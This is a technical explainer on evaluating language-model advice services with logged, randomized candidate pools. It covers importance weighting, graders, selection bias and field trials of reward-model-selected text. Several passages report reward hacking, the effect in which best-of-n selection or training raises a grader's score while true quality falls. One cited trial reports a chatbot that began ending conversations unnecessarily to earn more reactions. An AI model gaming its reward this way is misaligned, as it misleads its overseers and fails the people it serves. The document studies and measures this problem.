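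The proof finds a lower bound on the variance of the weighted outcomes Wy, which the estimate averages. This variance is at least the average of W² times the variance of y given the context and the response. Keeping only the responses in T and replacing their outcome variances with the smallest one can only lower this average, leaving σ_T² times the average of W² over T. The average of W² over T equals (α²/β)(1 + χ²). Dividing the resulting product by n and taking the square root gives the bound.

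To apply it, they defined T so that α is 0.9 and estimated β as the share of logged responses that fell in T. They call β target-typicality coverage. Coverage was 49% for the changed instructions, 26% for the unhelpful policy and 19% for the larger model. They advise against relying on a log when coverage is below 70%. The clone passed with 80%, but an identical policy should have scored 90%, and the gap is another sign of errors in the probabilities.

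Landesberg and Narayan report that the standard errors were inflated by factors of 24 to 61. Low coverage alone doesn't account for most of this, since α/√β is about 2.1 at 19% coverage and about 1.3 at 49%. If the reported factors are the product of the bound's two penalties, nearly all the inflation comes from χ², which has to be estimated from the same unreliable text probabilities. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate errors in the probabilities from real differences between the policies.

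Their simulation avoids this difficulty by using exact probabilities. They generated sequences of 25 to 400 tokens under a logging policy and evaluated policies that differed from it to varying degrees. For medium and large differences, coverage fell from above 80% at 25 tokens to below 1% at 400, and the typical error of the weighted estimate rose from about 0.02 to about 0.5. More accurate probabilities alone would therefore not make weighting usable for advice of ordinary length. They think weighting may remain usable for short outputs, nearly identical policies, and choices among a few options. A candidate pool reduces the problem to the last of these.

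### Freezing a pool and drawing from it

With a pool, the service lets the model write several drafts and then makes its own random choice among them. In each explored case it takes these steps:

1. Generate several candidate pieces of advice for this person, and apply any safety checks now.
2. Freeze the wording. Nobody may edit a candidate after this point.
3. Remove duplicates.
4. Save every remaining text, along with the context and every grader's score for each text.
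5. Draw one candidate with an ordinary random number generator, and record the serving probability of each candidate.
6. Serve the chosen text exactly as saved, and log the outcome when it is known.

Removing duplicates keeps the recorded probabilities correct. Suppose the model writes five drafts for the warehouse worker and two are identical. If the service draws from all five and records 0.2 for each, the repeated text has a 0.4 chance of reaching her. Its weight will be 5 when it should be 2.5, so any grader that prefers this text will get twice the credit it should. After removing one copy, the service has four candidates with a probability of 0.25 each. Two drafts that make the same suggestion in different words can both stay without making the weights wrong. Whether to group them depends on what the pool should contain.

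Freezing the wording matters for a similar reason. If a filter rewrites the chosen text after the draw, the person receives text that was not in the pool, and her outcome is recorded under the wrong text.

When a language model is the grader, the rounding differences that Fu and colleagues measured also affect its scores, so scoring a pool again can change which of two close candidates comes first. Saving the scores settles the top pick in each case, so nobody can change it after seeing the outcomes.

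### Entering the pool and being served

A text reaches a person only if the model writes it and the service then draws it. Let q(C|x) be the probability that the generator (the model and its instructions) produces the candidate pool C in context x. The serving probability p(a|x, C) is the probability that the service then draws text a from that pool. The service chooses p but doesn't know q, which is as small and as hard to compute as the text probabilities above.

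Comparisons within the pool need only p. Suppose a policy under test would get its pools from the same generator and would choose candidate a with probability π(a|x, C). Its full weight is

$$\frac{q(C\mid x)\,\pi(a\mid x,C)}{q(C\mid x)\,p(a\mid x,C)}=\frac{\pi(a\mid x,C)}{p(a\mid x,C)}$$

The unknown probability that the model writes a given text appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. With four candidates equally likely to be served, the weight for a grader's top pick is 4, even if the model had only a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of writing that text.

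Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, estimate how often people would prefer a language model's first response, using human rankings of another model's responses. They similarly separate the probability that a model generates a particular set of responses from the probability that it picks a given response within that set. If the set contains every possible response, all models generate it with probability 1, so the set probabilities cancel. In a simulation with seven possible responses, ordinary weighting was the least accurate method when people ranked all seven, because it had to use the probability of one ordering out of 5,040. The set-based version did well. Their cancellation requires the full list of possible responses, but an advice service's pool probabilities cancel for pools of any size, because all the policies it compares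 would face the same pools.

### Testing a grader that did not exist yet

The saved pools remain useful after the original test. Suppose a service has 8,000 explored cases with four equally likely candidates in each. A year later it builds a new grader and uses it to score the four saved texts in every case. The service drew the candidates at random before this grader existed, so about a quarter of the people, or 2,000, will have received the one the grader ranks first. The number would normally fall between about 1,920 and 2,080, and a count far outside that range suggests a mistake in the log.

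If 440 of exactly 2,000 people got an interview, the weighted estimate for the new grader is 440 × 4 / 8,000, or 22%, with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. If the service explores 5% of its cases, it also has 152,000 ordinary cases that show how people fare with the deployed advice. Comparing the two can reliably detect a difference of about 2.6 points, and detecting a smaller one would take more explored cases.

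If the service reuses these 8,000 cases to test a grader trained on their outcomes, the grader will look better than it is, so the service should set some cases aside before training. Testing many graders on the same pools also makes it likely that one will do well by luck. If ten graders are no better than the deployed advice and their tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significantly better at the usual 5% level is about 22%. Landesberg and Narayan recommend correcting for the number of comparisons and giving most weight to the ones chosen in advance. The old pools contain only what the old generator wrote, so the service cannot use them to measure how well the new grader would choose from better drafts.

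### When the generator itself is under test

A service may also want to know whether a new generator, such as a newer model or different instructions, would help. The old and new generators would produce different pools, so q would no longer cancel. The weight would include the ratio of the new generator's probability of producing the pool to the old one's, which brings back the text probabilities that using a pool was meant to avoid.

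Recommender systems have the same problem. In many of them, a candidate generator first reduces a huge catalogue to a short list, and a policy then chooses from that list. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Candidate Generators in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Amazon, estimates how a new generator would perform using randomized data collected with the old one. Items that only the new generator would propose are missing from that data, just as the text a grader scores highest can be missing from a pool.

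One of their methods restricts the policy to items that both generators propose. Another groups similar items so that each group has at least one old item, and uses the old items as stand-ins for the new ones. A prediction model can adjust for the difference between a new item and its stand-in. For example, if a new item would succeed 26% of the time and its stand-in succeeds 24% of the time, using the stand-in alone gives an error of 2 percentage points. If the model predicts that the new item is 1 point better, the error falls to 1 point. The model's predictions for both items can be wrong, as long as the difference between them is right.

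Wang and colleagues tested the methods on data from an online fashion shop with 80 items. They deleted 40 items from the log and estimated the performance of a policy that could choose any of the 80. A standard combination of weighting and prediction had a mean squared error about 3.5 times that of the method with stand-ins. Restricting the policy to shared items gave an error only 13% higher than using stand-ins. Twenty groups gave a lower error than five, which combined items that were too different, or forty, which put each old item in its own group.

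These methods work better for catalogue items than for generated advice. Two generators can list the same shirt, but two language models will rarely write the same paragraph, so they would usually have no texts in common. To use similar texts as stand-ins, the service would have to decide which ones are similar enough to have similar effects, and an error in that judgement would bias the result.

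An advice service can avoid this by putting drafts from both generators in the same pool and recording which generator wrote each one. Suppose each generator writes four drafts without seeing the other's, and the service draws from all eight with equal probability. Over 8,000 explored cases, about 1,000 people will receive the old generator's draft that a given grader ranks highest, and about 1,000 will receive the new generator's draft that it ranks highest. Comparing the two groups shows what the new generator would add if this grader chose the advice, although groups of this size can reliably detect only a difference of about 5 percentage points or more. The service has to do this while both generators are running, because a generator built later has no drafts in the old pools and testing it takes new explored cases.

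## Pools made of the graders' top picks

A service that wants to choose between graders can fill the pool with the advice it would serve under each one. For the warehouse worker, a language model writes, say, 16 drafts. Every grader scores all 16, and the service puts each grader's top pick in the pool beside the deployed advice. It also adds a randomly chosen draft as a control. It then freezes the pool and draws from it as before.

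Suppose graders G and H both score draft 5 highest, grader J scores draft 11 highest, and draft 9 is the random pick. The pool then holds the deployed advice and drafts 5, 9 and 11, each with a serving probability of 0.25. If the worker receives draft 5, her outcome helps test both G and H. If all three graders had picked different drafts, the pool would have held five candidates, and each would have had a lower chance of being served. The pool's size can vary from person to person as long as the service records the probabilities after merging duplicates. The service should also record which graders picked each candidate and whether it was the random draft.

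### The case for serving the graders' own picks

A pool of top picks contains the drafts each grader would choose if the service deployed it, so the test is directly relevant to what the service will do next. Drafts that no grader picks would use up cases without adding data to any grader's estimate.

Douglas and colleagues prove a general version of this point as their Corollary 2. For a deterministic policy, which always makes the same choice in a given context, the estimate has the lowest variance when the data come from serving that policy's own choices. A small calculation shows why. Suppose a grader's top pick leads to interviews for a share μ of people in every context and has serving probability p. The weighted outcome in one case is 1/p with probability pμ and zero otherwise, so its variance is

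$$\frac{\mu}{p}-\mu^2$$

The variance falls as p rises and is smallest at p = 1. With μ at 0.24, it is 0.18 if everyone receives the pick, 0.90 if the pick is one of four equally likely candidates, and 4.0 if the service draws from all 17 texts (the 16 drafts and the deployed advice). For the same precision, drawing from all 17 takes about four and a half times as many cases as drawing from the pool of four.

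Following the corollary literally would mean serving one grader's picks in every explored case, which would reveal little about any other grader. A pool tests several graders at once but measures each somewhat less precisely. An advice service that always serves the highest-scoring draft is using a deterministic policy, though Douglas and colleagues think such policies are rare among recommender systems, whose operators want variety.

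### Separating the grader from the generator

Suppose 24% of people who receive G's top pick get an interview, compared with 20% for the deployed advice. It would be natural to credit G with the 4 points. But the top pick differs from the deployed advice in two respects: a new generator wrote it, and G chose it. If an average draft from the new generator leads to interviews for 23%, then G's choice added only 1 point. Writing μ now for the average interview rate with each kind of advice,

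$$\mu_{\text{top}}-\mu_{\text{deployed}}=\underbrace{(\mu_{\text{top}}-\mu_{\text{random}})}_{\text{selection by the grader}}+\underbrace{(\mu_{\text{random}}-\mu_{\text{deployed}})}_{\text{change of generator}}$$

The random draft supplies the middle term. One per case is enough, because the service picks a new draft at random for each case, and the average outcome of these drafts estimates the generator's average.

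The split affects what the service should do. In this example it should adopt the new generator and could probably do without G. In another case, an average draft might lead to interviews for 17% and G's top pick for 20%, no better than the deployed advice. G would still add 3 points and could be valuable with a better generator. Without the random draft, the service could not tell this grader from a useless one choosing among drafts that were already as good as the deployed advice.

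Using the control can require a much larger sample. By Lehr's rule, detecting the 4-point gain over the deployed advice takes about 1,700 people per candidate, but detecting G's 1-point contribution takes about 29,000. Comparing G with H doesn't require the control, since both choose from the same drafts.

### Why the top pick is worse than its score

A draft usually gets the highest score partly because it is good and partly because the grader overrates it. We can calculate the size of this selection effect in a simple model. Let the grader's score be S = X + Z, where X is the draft's true quality and Z is the grader's error. X and Z are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

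The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the top pick's score averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5. Its expected true quality follows from a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give for this situation. With both means at zero it is

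$$\mathbb E[X\mid S=s]=s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The two variances are equal, so the pick's expected quality is half its score, or about 1.25. That is still much better than the average quality of a random draft, which is zero.

| Number of drafts | Top pick's score | Top pick's true quality | True quality of the best draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
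| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.34 |

Suppose the drafts for one person have an average interview rate of 20%, and both their true rates and the grader's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. The grader will predict a rate of about 25% for its top pick, but the actual rate will be about 22.5%. A service that trusted the prediction would plan to detect a 5-point advantage over the random draft, which requires about 1,100 people per candidate. Detecting the actual 2.5-point advantage requires about 4,300.

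The effect also makes it a mistake to compare graders by the scores they give their own picks. If the error's standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, the top pick of 16 would score about 3.9 but have a true quality of only 0.8, so the less accurate grader would appear to be better.

The random draft should come from all 16 drafts, including the top picks. If the service left out G's pick, the other 15 would average slightly below zero in quality, and G's advantage over the control would appear to be 1.33 instead of 1.25. If the random draft is also a top pick, it fills both roles.

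### When more drafts make the pick worse

In the simple model, true quality keeps rising with the number of drafts, but more slowly than the score. With real graders, pushing the score past some point can stop improving true quality or start to reduce it. This is called overoptimization, or reward hacking.

Gao and colleagues measured this with a large reward model standing in for human judgment. They used its preferences to train smaller graders of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then let each grader choose the best of n responses, a method called best-of-n. They measured the strength of selection by the distance d between the chosen responses and random ones, where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n. The true reward R followed

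$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where α and β depend on the grader. It rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and then falls. They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Normally distributed errors cannot produce a decline, so some of the graders' errors must have been of another kind.

One such kind is a wider spread of scores for bad advice than for good. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds that, for questions with right and wrong answers, selection can backfire when the wrong answers' scores vary a lot. For example, suppose half of all drafts are good. The good drafts' scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the bad drafts' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. A draft picked at random is good 50% of the time, and the top pick from two drafts is good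 59% of the time. But the top pick from 100 drafts is good less than 30% of the time, because most drafts scoring above about 2.85 are bad.

Unusual drafts can cause the same trouble. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes the decline to atypical responses in large samples, which the reward model misjudges because its training data contained too few like them. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start as selection gets stronger. The grader's scores go up in all four cases, so a service can tell which case it is in only by measuring outcomes.

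Training data also limit what selection can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, liken the task to picking the best of many normal draws with the help of M noisy comparisons between them. They prove that the gain over a random response is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2\rho M)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality and K is the strength of selection, roughly log N for the best of N. The factor ρ is the chance that a response in the training data would also suit the new prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the grader has no data on any others. Once N is well above ρM, extra drafts can't raise this ceiling.

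Their experiment used 128 prompts with 8,192 responses each, a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of truth, and graders trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each grader, they measured how many drafts it took for true reward to peak. The peak grew roughly with the square root of log M, though plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest grader. Under either fit, each tenfold increase in training data brings only a modest gain. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both used a model's judgment as the truth, so neither study shows at what number of drafts a grader of advice would begin to fail people.

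A more cautious approach is to pick the draft at random, giving higher-scoring drafts a greater chance. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions to pick from. Random sampling helped only modestly, and no setting was best for both safety and task completion.

An advice service should test with the number of drafts it intends to use in live operation, because that number is part of what it is testing. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that selection can return only what the generator has written, so its chance of finding a rare flaw depends on the flaw's frequency and the number of drafts. Suppose one draft in 1,000 contains a flaw that the grader mistakes for excellence. That flaw will appear in 1.6% of sets of 16 drafts, but in 63%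 of sets of 1,000. A grader that performs well with 16 drafts could therefore do badly with 1,000, or when used to train a new generator. The gain from selection may also shrink when the generator improves. Gao and colleagues found that a larger generator wrote better responses overall and benefited less from a reward model choosing among them.

### What top picks leave untested

Suppose all the graders learned from raters who like detailed plans. A two-sentence draft tells the warehouse worker to phone the foreman at her last job, and every grader ranks it near the bottom. It can enter the pool only as the random draft, with a one-in-16 chance. The outcomes will still show which grader picks best, but not that all of them regularly pass over better drafts. In the simple model, the outcomes from a pool of top picks would not show the gap between the best draft's quality of 1.77 and the 1.25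 of the grader's pick.

The order below the top also goes mostly untested. The random draft gives a little information, because it is equally likely to hold any of the 16 ranks whatever the person's situation. The service can compare people whose random draft G ranked in the upper half with those whose random draft it ranked in the lower half. With 8,000 explored cases and four equally likely candidates, each half has about 1,000 people, which is enough to detect a difference of about 5 percentage points, but the true difference in the interview example above would be only about 2 points.

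A grader built later is also harder to test. If the service saved all 16 drafts, it can find the new grader's top pick among them, but that pick will often be missing from the pool. A pick that no earlier grader chose had a 1/16 chance of entering the pool as the random draft and then a 1/4 chance of being served. Weighting still works, but only about 125 of the 8,000 people will have received such a pick, each with a weight of 64, and the standard error would be nearly 4 percentage points. Pools of top picks therefore best suit a service that already knows which graders it wants to compare.

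### Field trials of model-selected text

Several companies have run large user trials of text that a reward model selected or helped shape. What each trial shows about the reward model depends mainly on what the comparison group received.

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) came closest to including a random draft. On Chai, an app for chatting with fictional characters, one group of users received the chatbot's replies without any selection. For another group, the same chatbot wrote several replies and a reward model chose among them. Selection lengthened conversations by up to 70%. In a longer test with at least 10,000 new users in each group, it raised 30-day retention by more than 30%. Because both groups used the same chatbot, the gains came from the reward model. But the reward model had learned to predict signals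 such as whether a user would keep talking, and longer conversations don't show that users were better off.

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, sends emails that each feature one post. The subject line used to be the post's first few words. In *Let AI Entertain You*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared these lines with lines from ChatGPT. The figures are changes in the number of user sessions relative to the old lines.

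| Subject line | Change in sessions |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, first instructions | −6.5% |
| ChatGPT, told to extract a line from the post | −2.8% |
| ChatGPT line or old line, as the reward model chose | +1% |

The generator's lines did worse than the old ones when used alone, but using the reward model to choose between them produced a small gain. Choosing at random between the extracted line and the old one should have given a result between −2.8% and zero, so the gain suggests that the reward model often identified when the new line was better. The best version also limited the length of the lines, which may explain part of the difference. The reward model picked the more popular line in about 67% of test pairs.

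Zeng and colleagues also let their grader choose among up to five ChatGPT lines. The average score of the chosen line rose to 1.42 times that of a single line, but the live test showed no clear improvement over choosing between two. One would expect this if much of the higher score was error, though Zeng and colleagues suspect that a technical difference between the groups added noise.

In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe a Meta trial that used a reward model to further train a language model instead of to select from its outputs. The language model was part of a tool that suggests new wordings for ads. The reward model was trained on about 7 million pairs of ads that differed only in their text. For ten weeks in 2024, 34,849 American advertisers received either the reward-trained language model or the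 version from before that training, which had learned to imitate sample ads. The share of views that led to a click was 6.7% higher with the reward-trained model, at roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Both models had the same starting point, so the comparison isolates the reward signal much better than one with older ads would have. But the advertisers decided which suggestions to use and could edit them. Advertisers with the reward-trained model also created 18.5% more variations, and Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so some of the extra clicks may have come from having more texts to choose from. The trial measures how the whole tool performs when advertisers use it, and doesn't show how well the reward model's top pick would do by itself.

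The reward model ranked only about 57% of pairs correctly. If scores and true quality are jointly normal with correlation r, the expected share of correctly ranked pairs is

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

In the simple model, the grader's scores have a correlation of 0.71 with true quality, and the grader would rank 75% of pairs correctly. A figure of 57% implies a correlation of about 0.22, and the top pick of 16 drafts would then have a true quality of about 0.4 instead of 1.25. The real correlation is probably somewhat higher, since chance affects which ad in a pair gets more clicks. Jiang and colleagues also saw overoptimization. As training went on, the reward model's scores kept rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant, so they used a second reward model and human raters to help choose an earlier version of the text-generating model.

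*PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025), from the short-video company Kuaishou, reports a larger effect that is harder to interpret. Kuaishou introduced a new generator for phone notifications together with a reward model that chose among its drafts. The new text replaced the old in 85.2% of the notifications sent, and the click rate on the replaced notifications rose by 14.08%. The paper reports no group that received unselected drafts from the new generator, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the reward model. It also compares two sizes of reward model. The larger was slightly more accurate on past data (73.77% against 73.58%), but the smaller did better with live users.

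A better result on the measured outcome can also come with worse text. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a live trial in which a reward model learned to predict when users would leave a "love" reaction, and developers gave its score no, moderate or heavy weight in training a chatbot. Moderate weight raised the rate of love reactions by 9.7% and heavy weight by 28%. The chatbot trained with the heaviest weight also began ending conversations unnecessarily, which the reaction count alone would not have revealed.

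## Pools of varied advice written by a model

If a pool contains only the graders' top picks, it will include little advice that all of them rank low, such as phoning the foreman. A service can instead fill the pool with advice that tells people to do different things, regardless of how the graders score it. The outcomes can then reveal an approach that every current grader undervalues. The service can also use them to test a later grader that prefers advice no current grader would pick.

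A pool of model-written advice works only if the candidates suggest different things. A language model can write dozens of drafts for a few cents, but most of them may make the same suggestion.

### Many drafts, few actions

Suppose the model writes eight drafts for the warehouse worker. Six tell her to apply in related occupations, one tells her to phone former employers, and one tells her to tailor each application. No two drafts are identical, so removing exact duplicates leaves all eight. The service can pick one of the eight drafts with equal probability, or it can first pick one of the three actions with equal probability and then pick a draft that recommends it.

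| Recommended action | Drafts | Chance of serving the action, drawing over drafts | Chance of serving the action, drawing over actions | Each draft's serving probability, drawing over actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related occupations | 6 | 75% | 33.3% | 1/18 |
| Phone former employers | 1 | 12.5% | 33.3% | 1/3 |
| Tailor each application | 1 | 12.5% | 33.3% | 1/3 |

In 8,000 explored cases like this one, choosing at random among drafts gives 1,000 people the advice to phone, while choosing at random among actions gives it to about 2,670. By Lehr's rule, choosing among actions instead of drafts lowers the smallest difference between phoning and tailoring that the service can reliably detect from about 5.3 percentage points to about 3.2.

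Both draws give valid estimates as long as the service records the probability of each text, but drawing over actions makes it harder to test how well graders choose between wordings. If a grader's top pick is one of the six similar drafts, that draft's weight rises from 8 to 18. A service that cares mainly about which action works should accept this drawback.

Grouping also lets the service estimate how well an action works, even though it never serves the same text twice. The service can average the outcomes of everyone it advised to phone former employers and compare this with the average for tailoring. It should compare only people whose pools contained both actions, and weight by the serving probabilities if these vary. Otherwise the estimate for phoning former employers would include the effect of work experience, since only people who have worked before can do it.

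A convenient measure of variety is the effective number of actions. If a share sₖ of the drafts recommends action k, it is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k s_k\log s_k\Big)$$

It equals 3 when three actions are equally common and 1 when every draft recommends the same action. For the eight drafts above, it is about 2.1.

### How alike model-written answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of 25 language models. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts have nothing in common. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between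 different models, it averaged 0.71 to 0.82, so a service can't count on getting varied drafts by using several companies' models.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers with different ideas would be. As a reference, Jiang and colleagues give the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed part of the data and found that answers to the same request that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20% to 32% of pairs above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, though much less than the raw figures suggest.

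Counting ideas avoids this difficulty. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 50 from each, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a sculptor, the next most common comparison, in 18.4%, with some answers containing several metaphors. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Across all twelve, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify, and the effective number of ideas was 3.3. People's answers might be just as repetitive, since the river of time is an old metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that a language model had written most of them.

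*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, is closer to what an advice service needs because it counts two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Out of ten answers, GPT-4o gave 2.9 different ones on average and Claude 3 Opus gave 2.0. Asked for the best car to buy in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers printed in the paper, while eight human writers each named a different car. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The classifier that judged whether answers differed agreed with human labels on only 79% of test pairs (an appendix gives 71%).

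Smaller models gave more varied answers, but variety is of little use if the answers are bad. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, gave 6.7 different answers out of ten, but it scored 2.8 out of 10 on a measure that combines variety with quality, below GPT-4o's 3.3.

### Why graders may share the generator's habits

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the sameness to the people who rate model outputs. They propose that raters prefer familiar text, and that the reward a model learns for answer y to request x is therefore

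$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, π_ref is the probability that a model would write it before any training on ratings, and α measures the preference for typical text. They fitted this equation to 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model supplied the probabilities, so raters found the more typical answer more helpful. Some of that preference may be reasonable, because a typical answer can be clearer as well as more familiar.

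Standard training on such rewards includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. The trained model then writes equally good answers with probabilities proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Suppose three pieces of advice would work equally well, and the original model writes them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If γ is 3, the trained model writes them about 88.5%, 11.1% and 0.4% of the time. The chance that the third piece appears at least once in 16 drafts falls from 81% to about 6%.

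A reward model trained on the same kind of ratings would also tend to score unfamiliar advice lower. The generator would then seldom write such advice, and the grader would rank it low when it appeared. Generating more drafts and serving the top-ranked one would fix neither problem. A service would have to deliberately put unfamiliar advice in the pool to find out whether it sometimes works better.

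### Asking the model for variety

The simplest remedy is to ask for several answers at once, so the model can see what it has already written. The method in *Verbalized Sampling* also asks the model to state a probability for each answer. In creative writing, this raised an embedding-based measure of variety to 1.6–2.1 times its level when the model wrote one answer at a time. Human raters rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

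| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain in variety came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise reports that asking the model to state probabilities works about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers in one list. In *NoveltyBench*, asking for a different answer each time, with the earlier answers kept in the conversation, gave about as much variety as the eight human writers. Rephrasing the request or telling the model to be original helped only slightly.

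The probabilities that a model states in its answer don't affect which candidate a person receives, so they are not serving probabilities. A service should discard them and make its own draw from the frozen pool. The drafts in a list depend on each other, but this doesn't matter because every grader is given the same list.

The service should also tell the model to recommend one main action per draft. In the metaphor experiment, 132 of the 750 answers offered several metaphors to choose from, and 26 of the 37 comparisons that the labelling model found appeared only in those answers. An advice model that behaved this way would mention unusual actions only late in a list of options. Those actions would seem to be in the pool, but the outcomes wouldn't show how well each one works alone.

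### A field study of exercise messages

*Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when a language model chooses the type of advice itself. For 28 days, participants reported their mood, stress and circumstances, wrote a short reflection, and received a message encouraging physical activity. Every message used one of four behaviour-change techniques: monitoring your own activity, stressing the benefits of exercise (gain-framing), stressing the costs of inactivity (loss-framing), or comparing yourself with others. Each day, the system randomly chose one of five equally likely ways of producing each participant's message. Participants then rated how helpful the message was from 1 to 5.

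| How the system chose the technique | Who wrote the message | Ratings | Mean helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Psychologists (fixed text) | 181 | 2.62 |
| Bandit algorithm | Psychologists (fixed text) | 191 | 2.76 |
| Language model | Language model | 188 | 3.79 |
| Language model with the person's history | Language model | 198 | 3.89 |
| Bandit algorithm | Language model | 183 | 3.79 |

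When the language model was free to choose a technique, it used gain-framing for 60% to 70% of messages. A bandit algorithm, which favors the options that have done well so far but still tries the others, spread its choices more evenly over the four techniques. Messages that a language model wrote scored about a point higher than fixed texts, and the three ways of choosing a technique for them did not differ significantly. Forcing more variety therefore did not noticeably reduce people's ratings, although a study this small could have missed a modest loss.

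The comparison between techniques is less reliable. Gain-framed messages had an average rating of 3.74, against 3.22 for self-monitoring, a gap of 0.52. But the language model tended to choose gain-framing, and its messages were rated higher than those from other sources. When Hofer and colleagues adjusted for who produced the message and for differences between participants, the gap fell to 0.23. Even the adjusted figure may be wrong, because the model chose the technique after reading what the person had written that day. Choosing the technique at random, with recorded probabilities, would have avoided this problem.

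Of the 93 people who enrolled, 54 took an active part and 28 completed the final questionnaire. Most were students, the average age was about 22, and the study ran during their final exams. Their ratings measure perceived helpfulness, not whether anyone exercised more. Although the language model was called "unconstrained", its instructions listed the four techniques with examples. A model without that list might have used a wider or even narrower range of techniques.

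### Fixing the type of advice first

The last row of the table shows one way to guarantee variety. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the same trial, describes the procedure. An algorithm chooses one of the four techniques, then GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, writes a message that uses it and takes into account the participant's situation and reflection.

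To test graders, the service should write a draft of each type and freeze them all before drawing one at random. If it draws a type first and writes only that text, it knows the type's probability and can compare types, but it has no other texts for a grader to rank.

Before freezing the pool, the service should check that each draft matches its label. A model asked to write only about phoning former employers may add a line about widening the search. If every draft contains the same extra line, the candidates will have more similar effects than their labels suggest. A language model can label the drafts. Labelling mistakes change how often people receive each kind of advice and make the average outcome for each action less accurate, but they don't bias the weighted estimate for a grader, because the service knows the probability of serving each text.

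The service could take its list of types from experienced job counsellors or from published classifications, such as the taxonomy of 93 behaviour-change techniques that Hofer and colleagues cite. Good advice that fits none of the types would never enter the pool, so the service could also leave a place open and ask the model for something sensible that differs from all the other drafts. Some types won't suit everyone, so the list may also need to vary with the person's situation.

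### Choosing drafts that are far apart

In the other approach, the model writes many drafts, an embedding model turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the service keeps a small subset whose embeddings are far apart. This approach doesn't need a list of types.

Determinantal selection does this by comparing the determinants of tables of similarities. For two drafts with cosine similarity c, the determinant is

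$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1&c\\c&1\end{pmatrix}=1-c^2$$

Suppose drafts A and B both recommend related occupations and have a similarity of 0.95. Draft C recommends phoning former employers, and its similarity is 0.70 to A and 0.72 to B. The determinant of the similarity matrix is 0.10 for A and B, 0.51 for A and C, and 0.48 for B and C, so a service keeping two drafts would choose A and C. For larger subsets, the determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the embeddings span, so adding a near-copy of a draft makes it almost zero. Some versions pick the subset at random, with probability proportional to its determinant. The service must still draw separately from the subset, with known probabilities, to decide which draft the person receives.

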